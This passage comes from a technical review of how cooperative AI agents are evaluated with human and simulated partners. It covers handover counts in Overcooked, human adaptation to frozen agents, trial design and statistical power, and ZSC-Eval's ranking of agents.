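Here player $j$ acts at step $t$ and player $i$ acts $k$ steps later. For each action, $\text{add}$ is the set of facts it makes true and $\text{pre}$ is the set of facts it requires.

In Overcooked, a constructive interdependence is in effect a useful handover. Biswas and colleagues count an interdependence as constructive only if it meets two conditions. The object has to contribute to the goal, as an onion does when it ends up in a delivered soup. It also must not go round in a loop, so the giver can't get it back unchanged and the receiver can't have held it before in the same state. This rules out two cooks passing the same onion back and forth.

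Four agents trained with varied simulated partners played in Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything, and in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can do everything alone. The agents were Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population-based training, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, and COLE, which focuses its training on partners it cooperates with poorly. Each agent played with a copy of itself, a human proxy and people. In Counter Circuit, it also played with a scripted partner.

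The script put onions on the central counter for the agent to pick up and cook. Over 50 games, COLE averaged 36 points and 0.60 useful handovers, compared with about 4.4 handovers under full cooperation. It ignored 89% of the script's offers. The Maximum Entropy agent averaged 43 points and ignored 76% of offers. Fictitious Co-Play and Hidden-Utility Self-Play ignored every offer and scored zero, so they also failed to cook alone, though the script may have been in their way.

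Agents with the same score could cooperate to very different degrees. Paired with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, COLE and Hidden-Utility Self-Play both scored 120, but COLE's pairs made 10.23 useful handovers per game and Hidden-Utility Self-Play's made 1.82. With the human proxy, the higher-scoring team cooperated less by this measure, as in the invented kitchen. Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 160 with 4.5 handovers, while COLE scored 100 with 7.52.

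The human trial had 36 university students, five of them in a pilot. After a practice round, each student played 16 one-minute rounds. An "offer" in the table is an action that the agent could have built on, such as putting an onion on the counter.

| Agent | Score, Counter Circuit | Useful handovers | Offers ignored | Score, Forced Coordination | Useful handovers | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
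| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| Maximum Entropy | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, score and useful handovers rose together ($r = 0.81$). This was almost inevitable, because each soup there needs three onions and a dish to cross the barrier. At 20 points a soup, the averages in the table come to almost exactly four handovers per soup for every agent, so the handover count gives little information beyond the score.

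In Counter Circuit, the correlation was only 0.19. COLE's teams made nearly four soups per game but fewer than two useful handovers, or about one for every two soups. Passing every onion would take three handovers per soup. The partner score in this kitchen therefore mostly reflects two cooks working separately. Even so, COLE ranked first with people on both score and handovers.

Two cooks who each take one pot and stay out of each other's way get no credit in the count, though that may be a sensible plan. A person may also put an onion down to free their hands, which the method would count as an offer. The published numbers also contain some slips. The Maximum Entropy agent's handovers with the script are 0.83 in one place and 1.83 in another, and its handover figures with the human proxy are identical to those with its own copy, although the scores differ.

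After each round, the students rated their partner from 1 to 5. In an extended version of the paper, Biswas and colleagues report average ratings in Counter Circuit of 3.33 for "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" and 3.31 for "My partner attempted to work with me". Both are slightly but significantly above the neutral 3, although the agents ignored most offers. Biswas and colleagues see this as a reason not to rely on people's impressions. People may instead be counting things as cooperation that the method leaves out, such as a partner stepping aside.

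Biswas and colleagues also tried rewarding cooperation directly, by adding 0.3 times the number of useful handovers to the training reward of three of the agents. Handovers rose during training, but the task score stayed about the same, so more handovers don't help a team much unless they save time. No people played with the retrained agents.

### People who adjust to the agent

A team may coordinate well because the person did all the adapting. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents always carried a finished soup by the same route, even when a person stood in the way. People learned this and moved. Carroll and colleagues think such learning helps self-play agents most, since their habits are the strangest. Liang and colleagues add that people can hide an agent's deficiencies by doing the task themselves.

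Paleja and colleagues give an example from Coordination Ring with an agent that Carroll and colleagues had trained with a behavior clone. When the person passed ingredients across the counter, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining game and the team scored zero. After repeated play, the researchers worked out that the agent's strategy relied on both cooks carrying their own ingredients clockwise. The team scored 40 when the person did this, but the person had to give up passing across the counter, which needs less walking.

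Adjustment doesn't always raise the score. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 games in Cramped Room with the same partner. After they excluded inactive participants, 23 people had played with a self-play agent and 18 pairs of people had played together. The human pairs improved steadily, while the score with the agent showed no significant change. Yet people who played with the agent delivered a growing share of the soups, so they had changed how they played. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid any learning by the person.

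Researchers can start to measure adjustment by reporting the score by game number. Most agents in these trials are frozen after training, so a rise over successive games must come from the person. Some of the rise is just practice, since Siu and colleagues' Hanabi players did better in their second set of games even though they played it with a different agent.

Swapping the agent partway through separates general practice from adjustment to a particular partner. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that people average 60 points in their first game with an agent and 100 in their tenth, then average 70 in their eleventh with an agent from a separate run of the same method. About 10 of the 40 points they gained carried over to the new partner, and the other 30 depended on knowing the old one. A second group should keep the original agent for the eleventh game, to show how people score without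 the swap.

A fixed human proxy is a useful control because it never learns. If an agent scores 50 with the proxy in every game, but its scores with people climb from about 50 to 90, the people's adjustment probably accounts for the difference. If people already score 90 with the agent in the first game, either the proxy is a poor model of them or they adjust within minutes, and telling which would require breaking the score down by minute.

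These controls matter more when the agent also changes. *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022) tested agents that adapt to a person's actions between two 40-second games in Counter Circuit, and reported the score for each game separately. Only two methods reached 20 points, the value of one soup, in the second game. The person had also practiced for one game by then, so a higher score is evidence that the agent adapted only if the score rises more than it does with a frozen agent. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, partly to show how agents adapt within a game, but longer games also give people more time to adjust.

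### Whether a learnable partner is compatible

If people can learn an agent's habits in a few minutes, it may not matter that the people adapted instead of the agent. People adapt to tools all the time, and a slow first game matters little to someone who will work with an agent for months. An agent that always goes clockwise may even be easier to work with than one that keeps guessing what its partner wants. On this view, a trial that measures only the first minute underrates a predictable agent.

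The reply is good, and the results from McDonald and Gonzalez's human pairs support it. Those pairs also started as strangers and needed many games to improve, so needing practice doesn't by itself make an agent incompatible with people.

But practice with an agent does not always raise the score much. In Paleja and colleagues' Coordination Ring example, the team reached only 40 points after the person learned the agent's habits. In their main trial, 50 people were split evenly across five conditions, and each person played four games in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, Optional Collaboration, scores improved significantly only in the two conditions where the agent's policy could change between games, either because the person edited it or because the agent retrained. People with a fixed partner, including the Fictitious Co-Play agent, did not improve significantly, though a trial with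 four games and ten people per group could easily miss a modest gain.

A learnable partner would be one with which people improve quickly and eventually score about as well as with a familiar human partner. The gain from teaming can be measured again once scores stop rising. If it's still negative, the person has learned to avoid interfering with the agent.

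## How human trials are run and when simulated partners can replace them

The same agent can get different partner scores in two trials because the researchers recruited different people, paid them differently or let them play for longer. Each of these choices can distort a particular conclusion.

### Who takes part

Most Overcooked trials use crowd workers or students. Strouse and colleagues recruited only US residents on Prolific who had at least 20 approved studies and an approval rate of 95% or more. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recruited 145 participants aged 18 to 35 through a university. Seventy of them had played the original video game.

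Which partner does better in a trial can depend on who takes part. In the Hanabi trial of piKL3, participants as a whole did better with piKL3 than with a human expert. But the quarter who were experts themselves did better with the human expert, by 3.85 points, while the others did better with piKL3, by an average of 4.8 points. On these figures, the human expert would have won if more than about 56% of the participants had been experts, so a trial on a site for keen Hanabi players could have reached the opposite conclusion with the same two partners.

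### One agent or several

Carroll and colleagues gave each person one agent and compared separate groups. Strouse and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had each person play with several agents. With separate groups, one agent may look better only because it happened to get the better players. If $n$ people play with each agent, the variance of the difference between two agents' averages is

$$\frac{2(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2)}{n} \text{ with separate groups,} \qquad \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n} \text{ with the same people,}$$

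where $\sigma_p$ measures how much people differ in skill and $\sigma_e$ measures the remaining variation in each person's results.

People can differ greatly in skill. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, alone. The standard deviation of their average scores was 211 points. If people varied as much when playing with agents, a trial that gave each agent its own 25 players would have a standard error of about 60 points on the difference between two agents. The agents in the study differed by less than 30 points on average with simulated partners. Having everyone play with every agent removes most of this noise, as long as skill raises scores by about the same amount with each agent.

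The drawback of having each participant play with several agents is that people learn as they go. By the last of the 20 games in Strouse and colleagues' study, a participant had practised for 19 minutes, mostly with other agents. Randomising the order spreads this practice evenly, so the comparison between agents stays fair, but the average result no longer describes a person's first game with an agent.

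One lucky training run can also make a method look better in a trial than it is, because two runs of the same method may produce agents of different quality. Simmons and colleagues therefore plan to use ten separately trained agents per method in a larger trial, with ten people playing each agent.

### What participants know

People treat a partner differently when they know it is an AI. Diplomacy players who knew which player was the AI agent Cicero lied to it more often than to each other. In the no-press Diplomacy tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues hid which player was their agent, Diplodocus, so the scores can't show how well it would do with people who recognised it.

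In two-player games the person usually knows the partner is a program, so researchers hide only which program it is. Wang and colleagues identified agents by the colour of the cook's hat. People notice such labels, and a participant in Strouse and colleagues' study remarked that "the one in pink was the fastest overall". Simmons and colleagues plan to give each type of agent the same colour for all 100 participants in their trial. If people trust blue more than red, this will appear in the survey as a preference for one training method. Shuffling the colours between participants would avoid the problem.

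### What they earn

Strouse and colleagues paid participants $4.00 plus $0.10 for every dish served. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 dishes, and made up more than 60% of their pay. Such a bonus gives people a reason to go along with the agent even when they would rather do something else, so it can hide that an agent ignores its partner's wishes. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, participants' favourite agent was only about level with the others in the two simplest kitchens when people were trying to score as highly as possible.

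The form of the bonus can also affect scores. Wang and colleagues paid participants an extra 5 yuan for each kitchen in which they scored at least 160 points with any one of the seven agents. A participant who did so with the second agent had less reason to try hard with the remaining five. The agents' order was random, so this favoured no particular agent, but it may have made their scores more alike.

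Players in the Diplomacy tournament were paid by the hour, so their pay did not depend on the result. Any who played carelessly would have left more of the score for the agent.

### How long they play

An average over many games mixes a person's first attempts with how they play after learning the agent's habits. Simmons and colleagues are mainly interested in first meetings, but they plan to average 20 landings with each type of agent, at about ten seconds each. If someone averages 50 points over the first five landings and 100 over the other 15, the overall average is 87.5, which mostly reflects how they play once they know the agent. Reporting the first five separately would fix this, though five landings per person give a noisier estimate.

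The contractor who ran the Diplomacy tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, until Bakhtin and colleagues noticed. The agents had trained for the intended range of end dates, so in these games they may have planned for turns that were never played.

### How many games it takes to separate two agents

In the tournament, Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and the best response to a clone averaged 23%. Each average had a standard error of about 4 points over 50 games. The standard error of the difference is

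$$\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7$$

so the gap of 4 points is only 0.7 standard errors, and luck could easily have produced it.

A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of games. For a 4-point gap to equal two standard errors, the standard error of the difference has to fall to 2, and that of each average to $\sqrt{2}$. The number of games needed for each agent is then

$$n = 50 \times \left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 = 400$$

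Two agents would need 800 games, four times as many as the whole tournament, and each game takes six people a few hours.

If the true gap is exactly 4 points, even 400 games per agent would give only a 50% chance of a clear result, because the measured gap will fall below 4 about half the time. For an 80% chance, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes roughly 780 games per agent. With the 50 games that Bakhtin and colleagues ran, the chance was about 10%.

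The calculation treats every game as independent, but one person played in 57 of the 200 games and another in 51, so a few players' habits may have affected the averages. Fifty games were still enough to detect a large difference, as Diplodocus-High beat DORA by 14 points, or 2.8 standard errors.

### What a simulated partner has to get right

Simulated partners are much cheaper than human ones. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested their agents in games with a population of other agents. With 1,000 games per test, the standard errors were about 1 point.

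A simulated partner can stand in for people when it ranks agents as people would. For any two agents $\pi$ and $\pi'$ under comparison,

$$S_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > S_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{exactly when} \quad S_{\text{human}}(\pi) > S_{\text{human}}(\pi')$$

The scores themselves can be wrong. A proxy that gives every agent 40 points too few still picks the right winner.

Large differences between agents in simulation often also appear with human partners. Both Diplodocus agents ranked highest, with the best response behind them and DORA last, in games against a population of agents and in the tournament with people. Strouse and colleagues used simulated partners as a "cheap proxy" to decide which agents to test with people, and Fictitious Co-Play came first with both. But if a proxy wrongly ranks a good agent low, researchers may never test it with people and so never discover the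 mistake.

Simulated partners are less dependable for measuring the gap between agents. Diplodocus-High led the best-response agent by 10 points among agents and by 4 among people, and Diplodocus-Low's lead fell from 11 points to 3. Carroll and colleagues' clone-trained agent also had a smaller advantage with people than with the proxy. The Diplomacy population may have favoured Diplodocus, because several of the agents in it used the same planning method. But the human scores are too uncertain to rule out a true gap of 10 points, so the gap may not have shrunk.

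Gaps between agents in cross-play can also grow or reverse when the agents play with people. Hu and colleagues' two Hanabi bots scored nearly the same in one cross-play test but very differently with people. In Siu and colleagues' larger trial, the agents with the best cross-play scores did worse with people than the off-belief agents.

### ZSC-Eval

To check the ranking condition, Wang and colleagues ranked five Overcooked agents separately by their scores with people, a human proxy, self-play partners, and partners from their own toolkit, ZSC-Eval.

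The toolkit starts with partners that have private rewards, much like those in Hidden-Utility Self-Play. Each trains on the game's reward plus a bonus or penalty for up to three kinds of event, while a second agent learns the best response to it. Wang and colleagues produced up to 194 such partners per kitchen and threw out any that couldn't deliver a soup with their best response.

They then chose a varied subset of partners by comparing the best responses to them, because partners who behave differently may have the same best response. For example, if one dawdles and another wanders, the best response to both may be to do all the cooking. They described each best response by how often each event occurs in its games, put the similarities between these descriptions in a matrix, and looked for the subset whose matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if two partners have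 identical best responses. The final set also includes earlier, weaker versions of the chosen partners.

ZSC-Eval scores an agent by how close it comes to the best that anyone could do with each partner:

$$\frac{S(\pi, \rho)}{S(\text{BR}(\rho), \rho)}$$

where $\text{BR}(\rho)$ is the best response to partner $\rho$. If an agent earns 60 points with a weak partner whose best response earns 80, its ratio is 0.75. If it earns 100 with a strong partner whose best response earns 200, its ratio is 0.5. An average of raw scores would count the second result as the better one, although the agent wasted half of what that partner could do. With this measure, Wang and colleagues found that current methods do worse with expert partners than with moderate ones.

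The table gives the rank correlation between the agents' results with each set of simulated partners and their results with people, where 1 means the same order. The columns marked "without self-play" are recalculated from the published ranks after removing the self-play agent, which came last every time.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Without self-play | Counter Circuit | Without self-play |
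|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Self-play partners | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

Every kind of partner could identify the worst agent, but choosing among the better ones was harder. In Counter Circuit, the human proxy's top agent ranked third with people, and the self-play partners' top agent ranked fourth.

ZSC-Eval's partners did best, but the test covered only five agents in two kitchens. One of the five methods, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, may also have an advantage because it trained with partners similar to ZSC-Eval's. People and ZSC-Eval both ranked it first in Counter Circuit, but in Coordination Ring ZSC-Eval ranked it second and people ranked it third.

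### Failures that an average hides

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that average reward is a poor guide to robustness. They borrow unit tests from software engineering. A designer thinks of awkward situations, such as a partner who stands still in front of the pot, and checks that the agent does something sensible in each. Their tests for Overcooked showed effects of their training changes that average reward mostly didn't. They also found that training with several human clones instead of one made agents more robust with unfamiliar simulated partners, a result that Strouse and colleagues thought worth testing with people.

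ZSC-Eval only partly addresses this concern. Its partners are varied, but its summary score is an interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. Suppose one agent scores 100 with each of ten partners, and another scores 111 with nine of them and zero with the tenth. Their averages are almost equal, but their interquartile means are 100 and 111, so the agent that fails completely with one partner looks better. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the spread of scores, but the interquartile range they suggest leaves out the worst quarter too.

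### A claim that rests on cloned people

Some papers on human–AI coordination never have people play with the agent. One example, *BCR-DRL* (Hao, Nakisa and colleagues, 2024), adds two rewards to an agent's training to make it explore unusual actions, one of which takes its partner's actions into account. The agent earned about 20% more than rival methods in Cramped Room, learned about 38% faster in Asymmetric Advantages, and gained little in Coordination Ring.

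Hao and colleagues used only behavior clones as Overcooked partners, one for training and another for testing. In a second game, about exploring a grid, the "human" was a program that acted at random once every ten steps. They ran 2,000 test games per kitchen, which makes the averages precise for these clones but no more representative of play with people.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also report, without giving figures, that their agent coordinated better with real people in preliminary games than it had with the clones. They noticed that the clones sometimes froze, so part of the 20% may come from coping better with a partner that has stopped moving. The rival agents would probably also do better with real people than with the clones, so the improvement doesn't show that the new agent would keep its lead.

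### Testing cross-play with people

Simmons and colleagues have proposed a trial to test whether cross-play rankings also hold with human partners. In their version of Lunar Lander, one player fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

An agent for the main engine trained with 45 simulated partners that have human limits. These partners see the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, need another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and must then pause before acting again. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt. These limits are meant to make the partners play more like people without using any recorded human games.

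A first check compared the limited partners with 20 people who played alone. People held the side thrusters for 299 milliseconds at a time on average, compared with 280 for the limited partners and 47 for agents without limits. Over 22 features of play, the limited partners were closer to people than the agents without limits were, at a distance of 4.12 compared with 7.41, though two random halves of the human group were only 1.19 apart. The limited partners also varied much less in skill than people did, with a standard deviation in score of 50 points compared with 211, so a test with these partners would include few players as bad as the worst humans.

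Simmons and colleagues then compared this agent with agents from three other methods: population-based training, Fictitious Co-Play, and joint training, in which two agents learn together. Each agent played with new partners of the kind it had trained with and of the kinds the other three agents had trained with.

| Agent trained with | Score with its own kind of partner | Score with the other three kinds |
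|---|---|---|
| Limited partners | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 |

They conclude that the population-based and Fictitious Co-Play agents depend on the kind of partner they trained with, while theirs does not. But limited partners are the hardest for every agent, as Simmons and colleagues point out, and in the right-hand column only the other three agents play with them. The published averages imply that the agent trained with limited partners scored about 277 with Fictitious Co-Play's partners, close to the 280 scored by the agent trained with that kind of partner. Most of the apparent drop therefore comes from harder partners.

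Simmons and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same partners, excluding the kinds of partner that either agent had trained with. Their agent was level with the population-based and Fictitious Co-Play agents and scored 27.5 points more than the jointly trained one. The only clear prediction from cross-play is therefore that the jointly trained agent will do worst with people.

In the planned trial, each of 100 people will play 20 landings alone, 20 with each of the four types of agent, and then 20 more alone. When the paper came out in October 2026, the trial had ethical approval from the university but had not yet taken place. Simmons and colleagues will consider their main hypothesis supported only if their agent does better with people than each of the other three. If it does, cross-play will have failed to detect two of those three differences.
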